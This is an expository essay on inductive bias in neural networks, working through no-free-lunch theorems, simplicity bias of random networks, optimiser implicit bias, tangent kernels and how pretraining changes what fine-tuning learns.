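# Whether training a neural network selects inductive biases that generalise, and when its learned content can be trusted

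## What an inductive bias is, and how it differs from what a model has learned

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Every system that learns from examples has one, because examples alone never determine what to expect in a new case. Training gives neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots and image recognisers, particular knowledge and skills. It may also change how they learn from later data.

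### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network takes its input, such as text or an image, as a list of numbers. It uses the parameters to multiply and add these numbers through many layers, and produces an output, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Changing the parameters changes the output for the same input.

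To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that is large when the outputs on the training examples are far from the right ones and small when they are close. Gradient descent then reduces the loss in many small steps. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Before training starts, engineers also choose the architecture (how the layers connect), the initialisation (the starting values of the parameters, usually random) and the optimiser (the exact rule for the steps).

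Large models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the broad first stage, a model learns a task such as predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained parameters and trains the model on a smaller, narrower set of examples, such as polite answers or medical questions. In-context learning involves no training steps. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model extends the pattern to a new case while its parameters stay the same.

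### Three points and many curves

The line y = x passes through the points (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11), and its height at x = 0 is 0. The curve y = x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also passes through all three points for any constant c, because the added product is zero at each of them. Its height at x = 0 is −352c, so a curve that fits the three points can have any height there.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, use the same three points in a setting where the possible functions can be counted. Inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19, as hours on a clock do at 12. About 288 quintillion functions (19 to the power 16) fit the three points. At input 0, exactly one nineteenth of them output 0, one nineteenth output 1, and so on up to 18. The straight line outputs 0 there and the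 cubic curve outputs 9, so counting the functions that fit gives no reason to prefer either.

The preference for the line over the cubic may well be sound, but the three points alone don't justify it. One argument for the line is that it is simpler. Statistical learning theory offers a respectable version of this argument, which is to search a small family of functions because a small family is unlikely to fit the data by luck. The straight lines in this setting form a family of 361 (19 slopes times 19 intercepts). But as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the cubic belongs to a family of exactly the same size, made up of the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That second family looks contrived, yet whenever the truth lay inside it, a learner that searched it would do well and a learner that searched the straight lines would do badly.

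In a 1980 paper on the need for biases in learning, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition and then broaden it in a survey of the field. Mitchell argued that a learner without bias could only repeat the examples it had met. For each unseen case, half of the yes-or-no rules that fit the data give "yes" and half give "no".

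### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this observation into what is now called a no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from three features: hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, and she has tasted six. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, which gives four possibilities. Whatever method she uses to guess, she gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so her average error is one half, the same as for a coin toss.

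The theorem extends this to any number of cases. If all target functions (the possible true relations between inputs and outputs) are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data. Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, the standard practice of trying several methods on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Under his condition, keeping the one that does worst works equally well. The result holds when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but Wolpert noted in an earlier working paper that some algorithms do have an advantage under squared error.

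Most of the dispute is about the assumption that all targets are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next unseen bowl is still fifty-fifty however many bowls one has tasted. They think Wolpert needs to justify the assumption and has not done so. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already warned against reading the theorems as a case for the uniform distribution, which he uses only as a tool. For him, the main lesson is that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is applied to.

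Those problems are far from uniform. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the structure in a dataset by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, so a uniform draw almost always yields patternless data. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets, the labels compressed enough to rule out, with extremely high confidence, that they came from a uniform draw.

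A weaker claim is enough here, and it doesn't depend on the disputed condition. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such procedure does well. Every such procedure therefore has a bias that suits it to some situations and not to others.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner cannot begin with no bias and pick one up from experience, and they illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a very large population is born with a fixed function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor's function is right about those. If the first generation held every possible function in equal proportion, only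 one in nineteen of these survivors gets through the fourth day, the rate expected by chance. If simple functions were more common from the start, more survive. The same reasoning applies to a learner that tries to infer from a long series of past problems which kinds to expect. It follows that any bias a neural network gains in training will depend partly on the biases it had before.

### Content, built-in bias and acquired bias

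To separate a model's knowledge from its biases, it helps to define a learner more exactly, as a map from datasets to functions. Given a set of examples, a learner returns a rule for answering every input. Wolpert defines a learning algorithm this way, and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to pretrained models. The paper's "inductive bias probe" compares the functions such a model tends to learn with those that a theory of the domain allows.

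Let T(D) be the function that a particular trained network computes after further training on a dataset D. If D is empty, T(D) is the function the network computes now. That function is the network's content, such as the capital of France, how to sort a list, or a habit of apologising. Inductive bias is a property of the whole map T. It shows in how the function changes with D, especially in its outputs for inputs that D leaves out.

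An inductive bias can be built in or acquired. Built-in bias comes from the architecture, initialisation and optimiser, and is present before the network processes any data. Acquired bias is a change, produced by earlier training, in what the model will conclude from further data. The idea of acquired bias predates modern networks. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) worked on programs that described concepts in a fixed language and so could never learn a concept that the language could not express. They proposed that the learner extend the language, so that experience would change what it could learn next.

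Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard statistical methods take two inputs, the data and an explicit set of assumptions, and that one can fairly ask only that these methods do as well as possible relative to those assumptions. Fine-tuning is similar, with the pretrained parameters in place of the explicit assumptions. But nobody wrote down the assumptions in a pretrained network, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

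### A test with two models

Two models that give the same output on every input have learned the same content, but they may have different inductive biases. If their outputs differ after both are trained on the same new data by the same procedure, their biases already differed before that training.

Two models can have learned the same things and still generalise differently from the same new example, as two pupils studying an invented language illustrate. Mira and Tom have learned the plurals of the same forty nouns and answer "don't know" for any other noun, so they answer every question about plurals identically. Their teacher then tells them that the plural of *boro*, a lake, is *boroki*, an ending neither has met before. She asks for the plurals of *mero*, a wolf, and *sild*, a river. Mira has been grouping nouns by sound, so she answers *meroki* but doesn't know the plural of *sild*.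 Tom has been grouping them by meaning, so he answers *sildki* but doesn't know the plural of *mero*.

The same thing happens in a network small enough to work out by hand. Two networks, A and B, predict the price of a house from whether it has a garden and whether it has a garage. Each feature has its own unit, with an incoming weight and an outgoing weight. If the house has the feature, the unit adds the product of its two weights to the predicted price. In network A, the garden's weights are 10 and 0.1, and the garage's are 1 and 1. In network B, the garden's weights are 1 and 1, and the garage's are 10 and 0.1. Every product is 1, so the two networks predict the same price for every house. We then train both for one step on a new example, a house with both features and a price of 3, for which both networks predict 2.

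| House | A and B before | A after one step | B after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden only | 1 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| Garage only | 1 | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| Both (the new example, price 3) | 2 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its partner, because the partner determines how strongly that weight affects the output. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.01, the weight of 0.1, whose partner is 10, doubles to 0.2, while the partner rises only to 10.001. Their product goes from 1 to 2. In the evenly matched pair, each weight goes from 1 to 1.01, so the product rises only to about 1.02. Both networks now fit the new house equally well, but nearly all of the rise in price comes from the garden in A and from the garage in B.

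Researchers have known for years that this effect occurs in full-sized networks. In a common type of network, multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves every output unchanged. *Path-SGD* (2015) reports that two networks related in this way can compute very different functions after a single update. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes the same cause as the toy example, which is that when weights are unbalanced, gradient descent can make the small ones much larger while barely changing the large ones. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses the effect to pick, from these equivalent versions of a network, one that should train better.

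Networks with the same outputs can also differ in more than scale. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw the same picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary process and some by gradient descent, and finds that their internal organisation is very different. Networks that the paper calls unified and factored represent each regularity once and keep independent features apart. Those it calls fractured and entangled represent one regularity several times and mix features that should be independent. Pictures of the networks' internals establish this difference, but the paper only argues and predicts that fractured and entangled networks will learn worse later on. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to later training, when a network may lose an old skill as it learns a new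 one.

Real experiments can only approximate this test. Nobody can try every input, so two models that agree on ten thousand questions may still differ in content on the next one. Results also depend on chance, such as the order of the examples, so one pair of runs proves little. The test needs a small adjustment for in-context learning, because the new data are part of the input. Two models with equal outputs on every possible prompt could not differ at all, so the models need only match on prompts that contain no examples.

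The test also doesn't show where a bias came from. Mira may always have paid attention to sounds, or she may have picked up the habit in Spanish lessons, where a noun's last letter usually indicates its gender. To find out, we would need to test a second Mira who had never taken Spanish. Experimenters can make this comparison with networks by copying one set of starting parameters and varying only the earlier training.

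### What "select" may mean

Gordon and desJardins use "selecting a bias" to mean deliberately searching among candidate biases. People who claim that training selects a bias seldom mean this. They may mean one of several other things, such as that the bias merely results from training. Network A's lopsided weights could have arisen this way, simply because certain examples happened to come first.

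A stronger claim is that training favoured the bias because it lowered the loss. This is hard to establish because the loss ordinarily depends only on outputs, so two models with the same outputs have the same loss on any dataset, even if they would learn differently from further training. Engineers sometimes add a penalty on the size of the parameters, which can make the two losses differ. Training can still favour a bias indirectly. The bias may have helped the network learn from later batches of the same training data, or the parameters that produce the bias may also produce good outputs. Philosophers make a related distinction in biology, between natural selection that favours ways of forming beliefs and selection that favours particular beliefs.

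The most ambitious reading is that the bias also leads to correct conclusions outside the training data. Neither of the weaker claims implies this. Years of lessons in languages where sound decides the plural would reinforce Mira's habit, but it would fail in the first language where meaning decides the plural.

This raises three questions. Does gradient-based training select inductive biases, and if so, does it favour them because they lower the loss, or produce them as a by-product? Do those biases generalise beyond the training data? Which of the facts, goals and values a model has learned can people trust as a result?

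## Biases present before any training data

Since 2018, several research groups have argued that a network generalises mainly because of its design, and that almost any method of finding parameters that fit the data would work about as well. If they are right, gradient descent gives a network its learned content but selects almost none of the biases that make it generalise.

Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, which lets them fit even random labels. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and ordinary networks trained on the result reproduced every random label. So for any set of correctly labelled photographs, some parameter settings fit all of them and still fail on new ones. Gradient descent could end at such a setting, and the puzzle is why it rarely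 does in practice.

Many researchers credit gradient descent for neural networks' ability to generalise. They think it has an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others even when all have the same loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys attempts to describe this bias. Other researchers credit the architecture. Either bias would be built in, and the dispute is over how much the search method matters.

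### Why random parameters tend to give simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) defend the rival view in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map matches each setting of a network's parameters with the function the network computes at that setting. Many settings can produce the same function, as they did for networks A and B in the house-price example, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

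Even a unit with two weights favours some functions over others before training. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights u and v, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. For the input (0, 0) it always outputs "no". For (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) the output depends on the signs of u, v and u + v. If we draw both weights at random from a bell curve centred on zero, a quarter of the draws give "no" to all three inputs and a quarter give "yes" to all three. Four mixed patterns each occur in an eighth of the draws. The remaining two patterns never occur, because when u and v have the same sign, u + v has that sign too.

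Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, cite a proof that a random unit of this kind, with any number of inputs, is equally likely to output "yes" for none of the possible input combinations, for one of them, for two, and so on. Only one function outputs "yes" for none, while a great many output "yes" for about half, so the constant function is much more likely than a typical mixed one.

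In larger networks, spare units add to the imbalance. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies networks of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. When a big network contains a small one, the extra units always output zero if their incoming weights from the small network are small and a large enough negative constant is added to their inputs. Their outgoing weights then have no effect and can take any value. A function that needs every unit in the big network leaves no weights free in this way, so far fewer weight settings produce it.

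To measure the imbalance, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can combine in 128 ways, which allows 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, the counts closely followed a curve on which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function should come up about once in every 89 draws. If the curve holds for all the functions, the most likely and least likely differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can confirm only the top of that range.

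The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this by how well a function's list of 128 outputs compresses, and other measures of complexity gave similar results. They had expected this from a general bound on the probability P(f) of drawing a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that produces f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The idea behind the bound is that a likely function must have a short description. At most a thousand functions can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more, so someone who already has a description of the network can identify any of them with a number up to a thousand, which takes about ten bits.

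The bound is only an upper limit, so a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would also satisfy it. The evidence that real networks are biased comes from experiments, and not all networks are. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Yang and Salman that the bias starts to disappear in deep networks with certain smooth units and large random weights.

A simplicity bias helps only when the target function is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a small network, its errors on unseen inputs increased with the complexity of the target function, and it generalised badly on random targets.

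### How closely gradient descent matches random draws

A bias in random networks explains the behaviour of trained ones only if it survives training. Mingard and colleagues tested whether it does under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In their main experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to tell odd numbers from even ones. They treated two networks as having learned the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images. There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images odd or even, and a flexible enough network could produce any of them while still labelling every training image correctly.

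The researchers trained a million networks from different random starts, stopped each one when it made no training errors, and counted how often each labelling came up. They compared each frequency with the probability of getting the same labelling from a random draw of parameters that fit the training images. They could not make enough such draws directly, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose outputs match those of random networks more closely as the layers get wider.

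For the most common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average labelling had a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability for both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random draws. Mingard and colleagues also found good agreement on photographs of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and with several other optimisers.

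They suggest that a function with a larger region of parameter space is easier for any search to find, and they compare this to the evolution of RNA. The RNA shapes found in nature tend to be those that a great many sequences fold into, because mutation reaches these first. An outcome can therefore be common because it is easy to reach, even if selection does not favour it.

The match had limits, however. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% when the batch size went from 32 to 512 images, and larger steps reduced it to 2.14%. With a fifth of the training labels randomised, the agreement largely broke down. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for random draws, so whatever the optimiser added in that case made generalisation worse. Only 24.3% of the trained networks produced a labelling that the random draws also found.

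In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that results of this kind depend on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and don't carry over directly to the finite networks people use.

### The optimiser's own bias

In the simplest case, one can calculate the optimiser's bias exactly. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and predicts u times its first input plus v times its second. Its only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 5. The loss is zero for any weights with 2u + v = 5, including (0, 5), (1, 3) and (2, 1).

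Gradient descent starts from (0, 0), with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is (2u + v − 5) × (2, 1), so every step changes the weights by a multiple of (2, 1), and they always have the form (2c, c). These weights predict 5c, which equals the target of 5 only when c = 1. If the steps are small enough to converge, gradient descent therefore ends at (2, 1).

This is the solution of least norm, the one with the smallest u² + v². Every solution has the form (2 + t, 1 − 2t), and its squared length, 5 + 5t², is smallest when t is zero. The same result holds for any linear model with more weights than examples. Each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and any difference between two solutions is at right angles to all of those inputs. Gradient descent starting from zero can therefore reach only the shortest solution.

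The choice of solution affects the model's predictions on new inputs. For the input (0, 1), the model predicts 1 with weights (2, 1) and 5 with weights (0, 5). The starting weights affect which solution gradient descent reaches. From (1, 0), it ends at (2.2, 0.6), the solution nearest to that start.

A different optimiser can reach a different answer from the same data. Suppose it uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount. Starting from zero, u and v then rise together until both are about 1.67, so the prediction for (0, 1) is also about 1.67. This rule keeps the largest weight as small as possible. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that Adam follows the same rule when its running averages are switched off.

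For classifiers, *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* cites related results (2021) in which gradient descent tends towards a boundary with a large margin, meaning one far from the training examples. But Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that rigorous results are mostly limited to simple settings. They try to estimate the bias of working networks instead. If training stops where the loss still has a slope, they look for a penalty on the weights that would exactly balance it. The method recovers penalties that the researchers added themselves, and they have also applied it to dropout, which switches off random units during training.

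### Networks found without gradients

Researchers can separate the optimiser's effect from the architecture's by searching for networks without using gradients. The simplest method, guess and check, draws random parameters until a setting fits the training data. The search doesn't favour one fitting network over another, so if the result generalises well, that comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random draws.

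Chiang and colleagues (*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, 2023) reported that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than those that generalise badly. But Scherlis and Belrose (*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025) note that the tasks were very simple. Peleg and Hein (*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, 2024) attributed the result to details of the set-up. In their own experiments, gradient descent generalised better, and widening the network helped it but not guess and check. Peleg and Hein also observed that random networks can be biased towards giving every input the same answer, which makes them worse than a random function when there are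 few examples.

Later work partly explains this conflict. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, given that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a combination of a few patterns. The model is a product of matrices, each acting as a layer.

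Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers widen, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The proof covers units for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Other researchers had already proved that gradient descent does well on this problem, so good generalisation needs gradient descent in this case. Roughly, each number in the table is a sum over all the hidden units, and in a very wide network these sums become independent of one another, so fitting some of them gives no information about the rest.

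Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear units and random weights rescaled to keep their product at a fixed size, guess and check improves as layers are added, until it generalises perfectly. A product of many random matrices tends towards a table with a single underlying pattern, and a preference for few patterns helps on this task.

Madhow and Wang's proof, from October 2026, covers ReLU networks of any depth. It assumes that a small network of width w and depth d can compute the true function. A network picked at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit n examples then has, with high probability, an error on new cases of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The amount of data needed therefore grows with wdWD rather than with the large network's parameter count. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 and a large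 one of width 1,000 and depth 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million parameters.

This is consistent with the result of Alexander and colleagues on width. The bound still grows with W, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes useless once the network is wide enough. Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic because nobody could train a network this way.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments supported the volume hypothesis, had used far more. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues took networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 and explored the possible weight settings with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm takes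 a random walk through the settings, increasingly avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often, and uses this to estimate how many settings produce each combination.

The table gives results for the simplest of three networks. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image. Blind guessing would score 10%.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
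|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

As the training set grows from 30 images to 600, gradient descent's advantage over the typical random network falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits, and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The results only partly support this. If the advantage is measured as a ratio of errors, it grows on digits, where the typical random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

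A typical network that fits 600 digits, found without using gradients, gets three quarters of new digits right. Some generalisation therefore does not depend on selection by training, beyond the requirement that the network fit its examples.

As of October 2026, neither explanation has displaced the other. The architecture can account for much of generalisation, and the optimiser's contribution varies with width, depth and the amount of data. Most of the direct evidence comes from small networks. Guess and check is infeasible for language models, so researchers can only estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights would succeed, as Scherlis and Belrose did for the small model Pythia 31M.

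### When the easy cue fails

Most of these experiments tested networks on new cases of the same kind as the training data. The choice of optimiser may matter more on other kinds of cases. Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with ordinary gradient descent on points in a plane, where one class formed a single cluster on the left and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. A straight vertical line separates these classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends round the single cluster. Gradient descent learned a straight line that used only the horizontal position, while Adam learned a bent line that used both coordinates. Vasudeva and colleagues proved this difference for a simplified version of Adam with unlimited data, and also found it in experiments under ordinary conditions.

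Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on digits with a coloured patch that correlated with the label during training, then reversed this correlation in the test. Adam generalised better than SGD in this test and on benchmark datasets with other misleading cues. They don't claim that Adam is always better, since a preference for simple features often helps on ordinary test data.

This is compatible with Mingard and colleagues' finding that Adam and SGD mostly reach the same functions, because their test images came from the same collection as their training images. As long as the patch always goes with the digit, a network can score equally well by using either the patch or the digit's shape. The two cues lead to different answers only when the patch is misleading. By then the optimiser may have determined which cue the network uses, and the simpler cue can be the wrong one. The same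 difficulty affects arguments that training will give a model whichever goals are simplest.

### Only one round of learning

These experiments train a network from random parameters until it fits a single dataset. A bias acquired through training would show up when the trained network then learns something new.

Counting functions also cannot show how a network will learn from further training, because networks A and B would count as the same result. Even if gradient descent found every function exactly as often as random draws do, it might reach those functions through parameter settings that make the network learn differently afterwards.

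In the linear example, gradient descent ended at the solution nearest to its starting point. Earlier training could therefore matter by setting that point, as it does for a pretrained model. In a linear model, it can change nothing else, because a step on one example always affects the predictions for other inputs in the same proportions. In a network with several layers, training can change those proportions too, at least in the rich regime, where the network learns new features.

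## How earlier training changes later learning

A training step on one example also changes a network's predictions for other inputs, some more than others. When earlier training alters this pattern, the network acquires a bias.

### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a network outputs f(x) for an input x and takes one training step on that input. Gradient descent moves each parameter downhill by the step size η times the slope of the loss. For any one parameter, that slope is the product of two numbers: the error signal e(x), which is how steeply the loss rises with the output, and the sensitivity of the output at x to the parameter. A second input x′ passes through the same parameters, so its output shifts as well. Adding up the effects of all the parameters gives

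change in f(x′) ≈ −η × K(x′, x) × e(x)

Here K(x′, x) is the tangent kernel. It is the sensitivity of f(x′) to each parameter times the sensitivity of f(x) to the same parameter, summed over all parameters. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced and named it. The formula above leaves out an error of order η², which is negligible when steps are small.

The two house-price networks, A and B, had the same content but learned differently because their kernels differed. In network A, the garden's weights are 10 and 0.1, and the price's sensitivity to each weight equals the other weight. K between a house with only a garden and the new house, which has both features, is therefore 0.1² + 10² = 100.01. K between a house with only a garage and the new house is 1² + 1² = 2. With an error signal of −1 and a step size of 0.01, the formula reproduces the price rises of 1.00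 and 0.02. In network B, the two kernel values are swapped.

In a classifier, K becomes a small table of numbers for each pair of inputs, and a further factor keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, showed the effect by training a digit classifier for one unusually large step on an image of a 4. The network then gave a similar-looking image of a 9 a higher probability of being a 4, while its answer for an image of a 0 barely changed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to language models to estimate how training on one prompt affects the answer to another. The calculation covers only the first token (word or part of a word) of each answer, because including whole answers would make it much more complicated.

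Training on other examples can briefly affect a network's prediction for an example more than that example's own label does. Ren trained a small network on artificial data in three classes and followed its prediction for a point whose label disagreed with those of its neighbours. The prediction first moved towards the correct class, because the neighbours had large errors and large kernel values with the point. As the network learned the neighbours, their errors shrank and the prediction turned towards the point's own, incorrect label.

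### When the kernel stays fixed

The kernel K depends on the network's parameters, so training can change it. However, Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers of a standard network become infinitely wide, K approaches a function that stays fixed throughout training and depends only on the network's depth, the type of unit and the spread of the starting weights.

A small calculation for a network with one input and n units shows why width has this effect. Half the units start with both weights at 1, the other half start with weights of 1 and −1, and the network divides the sum of their outputs by √n. At first it outputs 0, and K for the input 1 with itself is 2. If gradient descent with very small steps then trains it to output 1 for that input, K ends at 2√(1 + 1/n). That is 2.45 for two units, 2.01 for a hundred and 2.0001 for ten thousand. When more units share the change in output,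 each weight moves less, so the sensitivities stay nearly the same.

Researchers call training lazy when the kernel stays nearly fixed, and rich when it changes because the network learns new features. Great width is only one cause of lazy training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that scaling a model's output can make almost any model train lazily if its output starts near zero. In their experiments with a two-layer network, large starting weights also made training lazy, and generalisation got worse as those weights grew. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that even infinitely wide networks learn features with other ways of scaling the weights, and can outperform lazy ones.

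A lazy network acquires no bias. If K is fixed and the network trains on one example (x, y) until it fits, its new output for any input x′ is

f(x′) + [K(x′, x) / K(x, x)] × (y − f(x))

where f is the function before this training. A similar formula holds for many examples. Earlier training affects the result only through f, which is the network's content. If two lazy networks share a kernel and agree on every input, they will still agree after any further training on the same data.

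The formula also shows that only a change in the kernel's proportions changes the inductive bias. If every value of K doubled, the ratio would stay the same, so the network would learn faster but reach the same result. In the rich regime the proportions can change, or, in the words of *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), "the network's notion of 'similarity' evolves". The single step on the new house already changes them slightly in network A, raising the garage's kernel value from 2 to 2.04, or 2%, and the garden's by only 0.05%.

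The proportions change by varying amounts in practice. Ren tracked the kernel of a digit classifier through about a thousand passes over the training data. The kernel's overall size changed a great deal after the first 30 passes, but the ranking of the digits by how much training on a given digit affected them stayed fairly stable. A large change in the kernel's size is therefore weak evidence of an acquired bias.

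A network's training may also be rich in one stage and lazy in the next. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) reports a 2023 finding by Malladi and colleagues that a fixed kernel calculated from a language model's pretrained weights can give results similar to those of prompt-based fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning may add little new bias, but it still uses a kernel that pretraining has shaped.

### A network that forgets what it learned and keeps the bias

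In most networks, pretraining changes content and kernel together, which makes it hard to attribute later behaviour to either. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) separates them in a diagonal linear network, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Like the house-price networks, it gives each feature its own incoming and outgoing weights. But each feature has two such pairs, one that adds to the output and one that subtracts from it. The feature's overall weight in the prediction is the product of the weights in the first pair minus the product of those in the second.

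Anguita and colleagues pretrain the network until it fits a first task, reset it, and fine-tune it on a second. To reset it, they set both of each feature's incoming weights to the sum of the two, and all the outgoing weights to the same value, γ. The adding and subtracting pairs then cancel exactly, so the network outputs zero for every input and its output retains nothing from the first task. But the incoming weights are still large for the features that pretraining used and small for the rest.

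Their Theorem 4.1 identifies the solution that fine-tuning reaches. Many sets of feature weights may fit the new data. Gradient descent with very small steps ends at the set with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on a feature with weight z is zero at z = 0 and has the slope

½ arsinh(2z / √k)

The function arsinh increases steadily, at first in proportion to its argument and later only like a logarithm. The larger k is, the gentler the slope, so features with a large k are cheap to use. When γ is zero, each feature's k is given by

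√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²))

Here b is the feature's weight at the end of pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. λ measures the relative size of the incoming and outgoing weights at that point. It is close to 1 when the incoming weights are much larger, close to −1 when the outgoing weights are much larger, and 0 when they match. When γ is zero, √k is also the feature's contribution to the tangent kernel at the start of fine-tuning, for inputs where the feature equals 1.

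Suppose there are two features, c is 0.01, and λ and γ are both 0. Pretraining trains the network to output feature 1, so b is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. After the reset, the incoming weights are about 1.005 for feature 1 and 0.141 for feature 2. The formula gives √k of about 2.02 for feature 1 and 0.04 for feature 2.

Fine-tuning then uses a single example in which both features and the target are 1, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit it. The total penalty is smallest when the slopes of the two penalties are equal, since otherwise shifting a little weight from one feature to the other would reduce the total. Each slope depends only on z/√k, so the weights are proportional to √k. Feature 1 gets 2.02/2.06, or about 0.98, and feature 2 gets about 0.02.

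| Pretraining task | Output for every input after the reset | Output for (1, 0) after fine-tuning | Output for (0, 1) after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output equals feature 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Output equals feature 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These networks pass the strict test for a difference in bias because they give the same output for every possible input before fine-tuning but make nearly opposite predictions after it. Since they differ only in their pretraining, they must have acquired the difference in bias there.

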